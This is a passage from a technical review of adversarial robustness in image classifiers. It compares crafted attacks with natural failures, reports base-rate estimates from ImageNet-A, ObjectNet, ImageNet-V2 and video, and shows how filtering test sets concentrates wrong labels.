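Real networks don't have perfectly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. In another test, noise with a σ of 0.08 made an ImageNet network classify 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189, though an attack allowed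 to target any wrong class found an error much closer, at 0.024.

A theorem supports part of the argument without assuming a flat boundary. For a given error rate on noisy pictures, a flat boundary keeps typical noisy pictures as far as possible from the nearest error. A network that sometimes fails on noisy pictures must therefore be vulnerable to small attacks on them.

This ties crafted examples to random noise but not to natural adversarial inputs, because the argument compares a picture with noisy copies of itself, and a photograph of a swimming alligator isn't a noisy copy of any training picture. Ford and colleagues' results show that the connection doesn't extend to every kind of image damage either. Training against attacks improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast, which occur outdoors. On pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, the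 training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation that could cover both kinds of failure. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

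E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this agreement survives the worst small change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training teaches a model to use any feature that helps it predict the label, whether or not that feature is robust. Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard image datasets contain many features that are useful but not robust, and that attackers exploit them.

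To test this, they chose a new class at random for each training picture, altered the picture slightly so that a standard network assigned it that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the pictures would look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after ordinary training. The slight alterations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify unaltered pictures.

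One objection is that the altered pictures may contain a little visible information about the new class. Ilyas and colleagues mostly answered this with their other version of the experiment, in which they assigned new labels by a fixed rule, so all pictures of one class received the same wrong label. Anything clearly visible then pointed to the wrong class, yet the new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4% on normal pictures.

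The online journal *Distill* published responses from several research groups. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics replicated and extended the findings. The interpretation is less settled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that Ilyas and colleagues studied only supervised learning, in which every training picture has a label, and it also examines the same features under self-supervised learning. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features need not be the only cause of crafted examples, and one respondent had built some that did not use them.

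The theory partly fits natural failures, because a feeder does predict a hummingbird in the training pictures and a network has no reason to ignore it. But the feeder is a *robust* feature by the definition above, since no small change to the pixel values will remove it. The same is true of a snowy background or a large fin. Training that discourages fragile features would leave these in place, and might make the network depend on them more. If this reasoning is right, making a network resistant to crafted attacks should do little to prevent natural failures.

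### Does training against attacks help?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against crafted attacks. For each training picture, it looks for the small change δ that increases the error J most, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the error on the changed picture:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

If crafted and natural failures had the same cause, adversarial training should reduce both. On ImageNet-A, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because the difference is about 37 of the 7,500 images and both scores are close to zero on a test set that ResNet-50 models helped to select.

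A fairer test uses more networks and takes their accuracy on standard images into account. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate why with two imaginary models. One drops from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and the other drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, but only because it was more accurate to begin with.

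Their solution is a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the standard and shifted test sets. (This ρ is unrelated to the one in Ilyas and colleagues' definition.) The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a line, on a stretched scale, to the accuracies of models trained without any special method for robustness. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard set usually score 70% on the shifted one, a model that scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted one has an effective robustness of 5 points.

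A model can have high effective robustness and still be worse in practice, if the method that made it robust also lowered its accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

This is the change in shifted accuracy when model f receives the treatment and becomes f′. A useful method should make both measures positive.

Researchers collected 204 ImageNet models and tested whether robustness to crafted attacks predicted effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a set of new, unaltered photographs that other researchers had gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among the models with special training or extra data, the correlation was practically zero (−0.05). Robustness to artificial damage, such as blur and noise, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. These correlations may be low partly because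 the models differed little in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, where the best result among the more accurate models was about 2 points.

Small changes between neighbouring video frames are an exception. Taori and colleagues used two sets of video clips and scored each model on the worst frame near a chosen one. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other, meaning they changed their answers less from frame to frame than their accuracy would predict. This makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do a picture and its crafted copy. But the models' average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, meaning ordinary models still got more of the worst frames right.

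Adversarial training also helped on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7. Li and colleagues report that EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 38.09% to 44.73% with AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training that adds crafted pictures to the training data. Training on crafted pictures can therefore help with natural failures, but the effect depends on how the pictures are used.

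Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped repeatedly across the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues studied. It was still unreliable, since one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness slightly below zero on ImageNet-V2.

### Evidence from vision-language models

Recent work on CLIP shows a much larger loss than the half point for ResNet-50. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared standard CLIP models with versions that other researchers had trained further on ImageNet pictures to resist crafted noise. These versions used two methods, FARE and TeCoA, each with weaker and stronger noise. Wang and colleagues also trained their own model, ΔCLIP, against crafted noise from the start, on a much larger collection of captioned pictures from the web.

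| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet under attack (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 75.5 | not reported | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14, larger input | 76.6 | 0 | 77.5 | 71.7 |
| FARE, weaker noise | 74.5 | 17.4 | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| FARE, stronger noise | 70.8 | 35.4 | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| TeCoA, weaker noise | 80.1 | 35.7 | 32.5 | 47.6 |
| TeCoA, stronger noise | 74.9 | 42.5 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
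| OpenCLIP L/14 | 72.8 | not reported | 46.5 | 59.9 |
| ΔCLIP H/14, larger input | 74.8 | 60.0 | 46.1 | 63.3 |

FARE and TeCoA start from OpenAI's CLIP L/14 and add security against crafted attacks. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures stayed within 5 points of the original, but on ImageNet-A they lost 30 to 51 points. A test on ImageNet alone would have suggested that the added security barely reduced accuracy.

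Jia and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 and concluded that training against artificial perturbations can amplify natural failures. But their robust models were also FARE and TeCoA versions of CLIP, and both methods expose the model to crafted noise while limiting the extra training to ImageNet. Their result therefore confirms the loss but doesn't show whether the noise or the narrower data caused it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the narrower data made CLIP overfit to ImageNet and lose some of what it had learned from more varied pictures.

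The table suggests that the noise matters too. Within each method the training pictures are the same, yet stronger noise lowered ImageNet-A accuracy by a further 17 points for FARE and 13 for TeCoA, compared with only about 4 and 5 points on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't include a CLIP model given the same extra training on ImageNet without crafted noise, which would be needed to measure the effect of the narrow data alone.

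ΔCLIP avoids the narrow data, and it scored about the same on ImageNet-A as OpenCLIP, which had no training against attacks. A model can therefore resist attacks and still match an ordinary one on natural failures. The training may still have done some harm, because ΔCLIP is a larger model with larger input images and different training data, and these differences could be offsetting a loss. OpenAI's CLIP scored almost 7 points higher with larger input images alone. A clean test would be to train the same model twice on the same varied data, once with crafted noise and once without.

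## How common are these images before anyone filters for them?

Nobody has measured how common natural adversarial inputs are among photographs in general, but two research teams have published counts that give a rough range for the collections they searched. These inputs make up between 0.1% and 11% of dragonfly photographs for a ResNet-50 classifier, and between about 0.4% and 2.3% of a large, varied collection for an object detector. Tests on photographs that no model filtered show that the rate depends heavily on which photographs are counted.

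### Defining the base rate

The base rate is the probability that an input from a stated population makes a stated model fail by a stated rule and is also easy for a person to read:

b = P(F and H) = P(F) × P(H | F)

F means the model's output meets the failure rule, such as "wrong class with confidence above 0.8". H means a person with enough time easily identifies the object. A program can estimate P(F) by running the model on a labelled sample. Estimating P(H | F), the share of those failures that people find easy, requires human reviewers. The reviewers also catch apparent failures in which the recorded label was wrong and the model was right.

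A low score on a filtered test set doesn't show how common these images are before filtering. Suppose a model fails on one photograph in 10 in one pool and one in 1,000 in another. A researcher could collect 7,500 failures by searching 75,000 photographs from the first pool or 7.5 million from the second. The model would score 0% on both collections, because each contains only photographs it failed on. A model that wasn't used for filtering, such as the DenseNet-121 that scored 2% on ImageNet-A, can score above zero, but its score depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the filter models, not on how many photographs the researchers discarded.

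An estimate of b therefore requires the size of the original pool as well as the number of survivors:

| Pool | Stage | Images | Share of pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly pictures for ImageNet-A | Downloaded | 81,413 | 100 |
| | Left after the filter models | 8,925 | 11.0 |
| | Left after the cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 1.8 |
| | In the finished set | 80 | 0.1 |
| OpenImages pictures for Natural Adversarial Objects | Searched | about 1,900,000 | 100 |
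| | Flagged as containing an error | 43,860 | 2.3 |
| | Confirmed by people | 7,934 | 0.4 |

### The dragonfly count

The only published count for ImageNet-A covers dragonflies, one of its 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded the 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist and reported how many remained after each filtering step.

The 11% that got past the filter models is an estimate of P(F), but it overestimates b. At that stage nobody had checked the labels, which came from the website's users, so some of the 8,925 pictures may not show a dragonfly. Others may be too unclear for a person to identify, or may show a second object that the network named correctly.

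The final 0.1% underestimates how common these images are, because two steps removed pictures for reasons unrelated to how easy they were to read. The cap discarded 7,473 pictures because their type of confusion was already well represented. The graduate students then took 80 of the remaining 1,452 and stopped for lack of time, although hundreds more were good enough.

A rough calculation narrows the base rate to between 2.9% and 6.6%. If "hundreds more" means 300, then 380 of the 1,452 shortlisted pictures, or 26%, were usable, and applying that share to all 8,925 gives the lower figure. If it means 800, the same calculation gives the higher one. Both figures rest on the assumption that the pictures removed by the cap were as clear and as well labelled as the rest. That may be wrong, since a very common confusion could come from a common labelling mistake.

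Even a perfect review of the 8,925 pictures would show only how often pictures meet ImageNet-A's strict failure rule. In Guo's replay, the 15% limit on the correct class's score removed about a third of the pictures that remained after the ten-crop test. If the limit removed the same share of the dragonfly pictures, about 16% of the pool would have counted as failures without it. A single network using the standard central crop must get an even larger share wrong.

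This rate comes from photos of dragonflies that iNaturalist users chose to take and upload. The rate for bananas on Flickr could be quite different, and no one has published the numbers needed to calculate it.

### The count for object detection

Lau and colleagues reported figures for their whole search, so the base rate can be calculated. Their detector made at least one confident error in 2.3% of the OpenImages pictures, and reviewers confirmed 18.1% of these, or about 0.4% of all the pictures.

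The 2.3% is too high because it includes correct detections of objects that the OpenImages annotators had not marked. The 0.4% is probably too low because it leaves out missed objects as well as blurred and partly hidden ones, even though a person can often easily recognize a car half hidden by a hedge.

Both percentages depend on the confidence threshold, which was 0.8. A lower threshold would flag more pictures, so a system that acts on less confident detections would make more errors than these figures suggest. Lau and colleagues give no counts for other thresholds.

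The rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated per picture or per object. The search flagged 43,860 OpenImages pictures, or 2.3 per 100, counting each picture once however many errors it contained. OpenImages has about 15.8 million annotated boxes, roughly eight per picture, so dividing the flagged pictures by the number of boxes gives about 0.3 per 100 annotated objects. Someone who inspects whole pictures needs the count per picture, but measuring how often a detector misreads an object requires a count per object.

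Lau and colleagues treat OpenImages as a stand-in for all the photographs people take. But many of the detector's errors were on objects outside its 80 categories, so the rate depends on how many unfamiliar objects a collection contains. The same detector would make fewer such errors in a warehouse that holds only familiar objects, and presumably many more along a coral reef.

### New photographs collected the old way

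Another approach is to collect new photographs without consulting any model and see how many a classifier gets wrong. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNet-V2 this way, following ImageNet's original procedure. They took photographs from Flickr that users had uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's. They showed paid workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture. The share who selected it, called its selection frequency, measures how readily people accept the label.

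From the same pool they assembled three test sets of 10,000 pictures, with different rules about selection frequency, and removed wrong labels by hand:

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet validation set | 0.71 | – |
| New pictures matched to the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| New pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
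| The ten most often selected new pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The easiest and hardest new sets differ by about 14 points, although all the pictures came from Flickr and people had checked every label. The description "correctly labelled Flickr photographs of ImageNet objects" is therefore still too vague to determine a single error rate.

The matched set attracted the most attention because it was supposed to be as hard as the original. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new pictures were slightly harder. If the drop had come from years of competition tuning classifiers to the old test pictures, newer classifiers should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

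Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. With only about ten workers per picture, the measured selection frequency is partly luck. They compare the problem to matching fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and look just like the rigged ones, but about half of their next ten flips will land tails. Similarly, many Flickr candidates with a high measured frequency were mediocre pictures that had been lucky. A high measurement was more likely to be genuine for an ImageNet picture, because ImageNet's pictures had already passed an earlier selection.

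A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Engstrom and colleagues suppose that the true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a lower average, among the Flickr candidates. If n workers judge each picture, the matched set is a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 10/14, or 71%, of the mixture follows the intended distribution. The other 29% looks like the unselected candidates, and this share shrinks as workers are added but never reaches zero.

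To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the matched set, so the matched pictures were less recognizable. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The new measurements still contained some random error. A standard correction for small samples lowered the drop to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the noise lowered it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

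Hendrycks and colleagues cite this result as a drop of less than 3.6 points, but 3.6 is the central estimate, and the true value could be as high as about 5. It could also be lower than the estimated range. Engstrom and colleagues didn't model differences in how readily workers select pictures, and they suspect that these differences explain more of the gap. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, 2024) reports another possible cause, that the old and new sets differ in how many pictures have several valid labels.

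A classifier loses only a few points of accuracy on new photographs of comparable clarity. ResNet-152 misclassified 21.7% of the original pictures and 33.0% of the matched set before any correction, far below the 98% error rates on ImageNet-A. Even these rates overstate the share of natural adversarial inputs, because they include every disagreement with the label, even minor ones such as confusing similar breeds of dog.

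### Household objects in unusual positions

ImageNet-V2 takes its pictures from Flickr, whose users tend to photograph things in ordinary positions. To reduce this bias in *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph objects with a mobile app, and randomized the backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, of which 113 match ImageNet classes. The researchers did not use a model to choose the pictures, yet classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on them than on ImageNet.

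Borji (2021) argued in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that much of this drop came from difficulty finding the object. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, whereas ObjectNet pictures usually show several. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and gave classifiers only what was inside them. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the full pictures.

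When Borji ran the full and cropped pictures through the same code, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. This is a fairer measure of cropping's effect than a comparison with the published scores, since Borji's scores on the full pictures were lower than those, possibly because the software prepared the pictures differently. The gain was especially large for bananas, from 26.88% to 70.3%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement on cropped ObjectNet pictures for a different family of networks.

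Cropping did not raise classifiers' accuracy on ObjectNet to their ImageNet level. Borji estimated that even a 25-point gain over the best published ObjectNet results would leave them well below it. Some of the remaining errors don't qualify as natural adversarial inputs, though, because Borji found that many ObjectNet pictures are hard for people too.

The drop of 40 to 45 points is also specific to the classifiers of 2019. In the 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored only about 5 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The two sets cover different classes, so this difference isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, but unusual positions clearly lower the accuracy of newer models much less.

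ObjectNet supplies only part of what a base rate requires. The overall failure rate is a sum over the conditions c in which a camera may find an object:

P(F) = Σ P(c) × P(F | c)

The ObjectNet pictures help estimate how often a model fails when an object is in a given position, P(F | c). They can't be used to estimate how often objects are found in that position, P(c), because the researchers randomized the positions. In a real living room, most objects are in ordinary positions, so the failure rate should be closer to the rate for those positions.

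### Neighbouring video frames

Video avoids the problem of staged positions because the camera records whatever comes next. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked one random frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames, or about 0.3 seconds, on either side. Four trained reviewers removed frames that were wrongly labelled or looked noticeably different from the chosen frame. This produced two test sets, one from each source video collection.

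They counted a model as correct on a video only if it classified every one of the similar frames correctly:

acc = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max over b in Sᵢ of L(f(b), yᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the set of frames similar to the chosen frame i, yᵢ is the correct label, and L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Compared with accuracy on the chosen frames, the median drop was 16 percentage points on one set and 10 on the other. A ResNet-152 with extra training on video fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first set and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the second.

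These drops reflect real failures on unaltered frames, but they are not failure rates per frame. Taking the worst of about 20 frames is a small filter based on the tested model's own errors. If a model failed on 1% of frames and its errors were independent, it would fail on at least one frame out of 20 in 18% of videos, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18. Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true rate per frame is probably higher than 1%, though still well below the drop for the worst frame. The drop was smaller when Shankar and colleagues tested all models on the same frame from each video, but that frame was still a hard one because they chose the one that the most models got wrong.

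Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, measured something closer to an average. They asked how often a model that classifies one frame correctly also classifies a particular neighbour correctly:

R = P(f(x′) = y | f(x) = y)

Shankar and colleagues put the resulting loss at about 3% for the best classifiers and frames up to 0.3 seconds apart. This is a better guide to how often a correct classification becomes wrong from one moment to the next, but it may be too high because Gu and colleagues did not have anyone check whether the neighbouring frames still looked alike. When Shankar and colleagues reviewed frames from the same video collection, they had to add missing labels to 41% of the chosen frames they accepted. Their review also reduced the drop for the worst frame by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

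Gu and colleagues also checked whether ordinary video produces changes as small as those in crafted examples. Studies of crafted attacks typically allow each pixel value to change by at most 16. In 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change to a pixel value in each pair averaged 213. Fewer than 0.01% of the pairs where the model went from right to wrong stayed within the limit of 16. So inputs like the altered panda almost never arise by chance in ordinary video, while visible but trivial changes that fool a classifier are fairly common.

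### Are standard test photographs unusually easy?

The error rate on an ordinary benchmark could be too low to serve as an upper limit for the base rate if the benchmark leaves out hard pictures. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* by measuring how long people need to look at a picture to recognize the object.

The study used 4,771 pictures of 50 kinds of household object, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet. Each picture appeared on a screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, and was then replaced by a patterned image to interrupt the viewer's processing of it. The viewer chose one of the 50 object names. Seven people saw each picture at each duration, and the study defined a picture's difficulty as the shortest duration at which at least half of them named it correctly.

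Most pictures in ImageNet and ObjectNet were easy, and nearly 90% of measured benchmark performance came from easy pictures. ObjectNet was no harder for people than ImageNet, despite its unusual angles. Most models were much less accurate on pictures that people needed longer to recognize, though accuracy fell least for CLIP models. In a supervised laboratory test, people who had 10 seconds to look were almost always right, even on the hardest pictures. Such pictures can therefore count as natural adversarial inputs only if "easy for a person" allows a few seconds of looking, rather than requiring recognition at a glance.

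Mayo and colleagues attribute the shortage of hard pictures partly to how researchers build datasets. Researchers usually include a picture only if several annotators quickly agree on its label, which tends to exclude pictures that take longer to recognize. The ImageNet-V2 results fit this explanation, since classifiers did worse on pictures that fewer workers had selected.

A classifier's error rate depends on the share of hard pictures in its input. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of easy pictures wrong and 40% of hard ones. Its error rate is 13% on a benchmark where one picture in ten is hard, and 19% on a camera feed where three in ten are.

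Mayo and colleagues show that two test sets contain few hard pictures compared with the range of difficulty that people can handle, so benchmark error probably understates failure in ordinary use. They did not measure the mix of easy and hard pictures in any camera feed, so their results don't show by how much. They also cropped every picture to the object, so their measure of difficulty leaves out clutter, a major source of errors on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

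## How many of the filtered failures are really wrong labels?

Between about a tenth and well over half of the images in a filtered collection can have wrong labels, depending on how strict the filter was and how carefully people checked the images that passed it. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the ordinary ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all misclassify. In ImageNet-A, where graduate students picked every image by hand, the share is about 10%. Removing the wrong labels leaves far fewer failures, but the remaining images are still hard for models.

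### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

A wrong label is a recorded answer that does not name anything in the image. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph, labeled "pier", of a suspension bridge and a cliff. The benchmark counts "suspension bridge" as an error, even though it is correct. Good classifiers will probably give that answer, so a filter that keeps images that models get wrong is likely to keep this photograph.

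A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a pool holds N images, and a share π of them have wrong labels. A fraction f of all the images survives the filter, and a fraction c of the wrongly labelled ones does. The filter then keeps fN images, of which πcN have wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = πcN / fN = πc / f

The filter therefore multiplies the share of wrong labels by c/f. If it kept wrongly labelled images only as often as the rest, c would equal f and the share would not change.

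For the 66 classifiers, Guo measured π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and θ = 61%. Solving for c gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 = 0.21, so about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived. The same calculation for correctly labelled images, (1 − θ)f / (1 − π), gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889 = 0.017, so 1.7% of them survived. A wrongly labelled image was about 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

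Only 21% of the wrong labels survived because, for the other 79%, at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong answer as the label. A perfect classifier would have "failed" on all of them. Many wrong labels name something that looks like the object. One ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

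Classifiers can also learn labelling habits from ImageNet's training images. When Volkov and colleagues corrected the labels, measured accuracy rose by at most 1.2 percentage points for classifiers trained on ImageNet and by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models that accept both images and text.

Some researchers deliberately use the same effect to find labelling mistakes. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that flags images whose labels conflict with a model's predictions. Of 500 sampled ImageNet training images that the method flagged, 58% had a wrong label, several valid labels or a badly defined class. Guo compared the 66-classifier filter with a simple detector of this kind, which ranks images by the average score that the classifiers give the recorded label. An equal number of the lowest-ranked images contained almost as many wrong labels as the images the filter selected,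 and 77% of the images were the same. A strict filter therefore in effect detects labelling mistakes, but people who build hard test sets keep the images it selects.

### The images that all 66 classifiers miss

Guo ran 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Sixty-seven of the classifiers had learned from ImageNet's labels, and the main results come from 66 of those. Another 22 were image-text models such as CLIP, and 14 had trained on up to billions of other images before learning the ImageNet classes. Two earlier projects had relabelled all the validation images, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images that any filter kept.

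Guo's main reference is ReImageNet, the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. They trained seven annotators, who drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight and named its class. Guo counts an original label as wrong if it matches none of the boxed objects, after allowing for duplicate classes such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". The second reference is ReaL, from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). People made the ReaL labels by accepting or rejecting classes predicted by models.

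All 66 classifiers misclassified the same 1,892 images, and ReImageNet includes a definite judgement of the label for 1,833 of them. Of those 1,833 images, 61% have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have correctly named a different one. Only 204 images (11%), or about 0.4% of the validation set, have a correct label and show a single labelled object.

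The 0.4% includes only images that 66 models all get wrong, so the share that any particular model gets wrong is much higher. The 204 images also may not be easy for people, since the annotators could study example pictures, model suggestions and reference websites before deciding.

The count also depends on which relabelling is right. ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is correct for 86% of the images. Both reject 3,008 labels, ReImageNet alone rejects 2,402, and ReaL alone rejects 4,448. The share of wrong labels in ImageNet is about 6% if both must reject a label, and about 20% if only one must.

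Earlier audits differ just as widely. Anzaku cites 6% for the whole validation set and 12% for a group of mostly wildlife classes, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimates about 20%. But both relabellings show that filtering raises the share of wrong labels. ReaL's labels show that 69% of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassify are mislabelled.

The 61% could still be somewhat too high, because both relabellings showed people suggestions from models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have nudged their annotators. If every classifier contradicts the recorded label, the suggestions probably will too. ReImageNet also omits objects that do not stand out, so a label for a tiny background object can count as wrong even though the object is there.

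In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found further mistakes in the reference, ReImageNet, on difficult images. They re-examined 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as containing no ImageNet class, and found that 197 of them did contain one. The original labels on those 197 images could still be wrong, because the class the team found may not be the one on the label.

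### Stricter filters keep a larger share of wrong labels

Guo also built milder filters by varying how many classifiers had to fail and how many crops of each image they saw. The share of wrong labels depended mainly on how many images survived, and much less on how the filter was made stricter. For 462 filters, a single curve fits the measurements with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

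θ ≈ 1.30 × π × f^(−0.47)

Each time the number of images kept halves, the share of them with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. One published filter keeps an image only if four specific models all misclassify it, which leaves 10.8% of ImageNet. For that fraction, the curve gives a wrong-label share of 1.30 × 0.111 × 0.108^(−0.47), or about 41%, and the measured share is 41.4%.

Wrong labels also make up a larger share of the filtered failures when the classifier is better, because it misclassifies fewer of the correctly labelled images. They account for 18% of the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 42% of the errors of the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. A test set filtered with a current model may therefore start with a larger share of wrong labels than older sets did.

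Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, appear to disagree. They compared 11 very different models and found that 11.5% of ImageNet's validation images were misclassified by at least 10 of them. They concluded that wrong labels amplify this pattern but don't cause it.

Their evidence on labels came from an earlier audit that found about half as many mistakes as ReImageNet. Even so, their conclusion fits the newer counts. At a similar level of strictness, 41% of the images kept by the four-model filter are mislabelled, so most have correct labels. The 66-classifier filter keeps only a third as many images, and most of those are mislabelled.

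Meding and colleagues also asked eight people to describe 300 images. The models' average accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on images with none. It was 61% on normally presented images and 34% on very oddly presented ones, such as those taken from an unusual viewpoint. The results held with and without the images known to have label errors, so clutter and odd views make images hard even when bad labels aren't the cause.

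Guo's curve is unreliable outside the conditions in which Guo fitted it:

- **Fewer possible answers:** For ImageNet-A's rule, which lets a network choose among only 200 classes, the curve predicts 60% wrong labels. The measured share is 24%. Limiting the answers lets fewer images survive, but it removes correctly and wrongly labelled ones alike.
- **Very accurate classifiers:** On CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. Filters made from the most accurate models left as few as 13 images, 7 of them mislabelled. The curve underestimates such filters because these models almost never miss a correctly labelled picture.
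- **New photographs:** All 66 classifiers missed 726 images in ImageNet-V2. By the relabelling that Anzaku reports, 67% of those images are mislabelled, compared with a prediction of 46%.

The builders of a new test set can use the curve to see when they are probably collecting wrong labels. To find out how many, they need people to check a sample of the images that remain after filtering.

### What checking by hand removed

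People checked the images that passed ImageNet-A's filter before releasing the dataset, and the check seems to have worked. When Guo applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, 2.3% passed, and 24% of those had wrong labels.

Guo then had a volunteer judge 200 pictures from the released ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer reached a verdict on 140 and found that 10% of those had wrong labels, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. This is no more than the 11.1% in ImageNet as a whole, so the released set shows no clear sign of extra wrong labels. The result also fits an earlier estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues that people agree with ImageNet-A's labels about 90% of the time.

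The comparison with ImageNet is indirect, since ImageNet-A's pictures came from websites whose labels may have been better or worse than ImageNet's. The volunteer also marked 60 of the 200 pictures as unclear. The share of wrong labels is 7% if all 60 are counted as correct and 37% if all are counted as wrong. On a small set of control images with known answers, the volunteer had missed 29% of the wrong labels, and correcting for this raises the estimate from 10% to 14%. In ImageNet, only 6.5% of the labels in these 200 classes are wrong. Hand selection probably removed most of the wrong labels from ImageNet-A, but they may still be more common there than in ImageNet.

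Volkov and colleagues give a more critical estimate. They looked at images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. On ordinary images of the 200 classes, this shared answer contradicted the corrected labels 2.57% of the time. On the 3,541 ImageNet-A pictures where the two models agreed, it contradicted the recorded label 14.80% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to wrong labels:

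(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433 pictures

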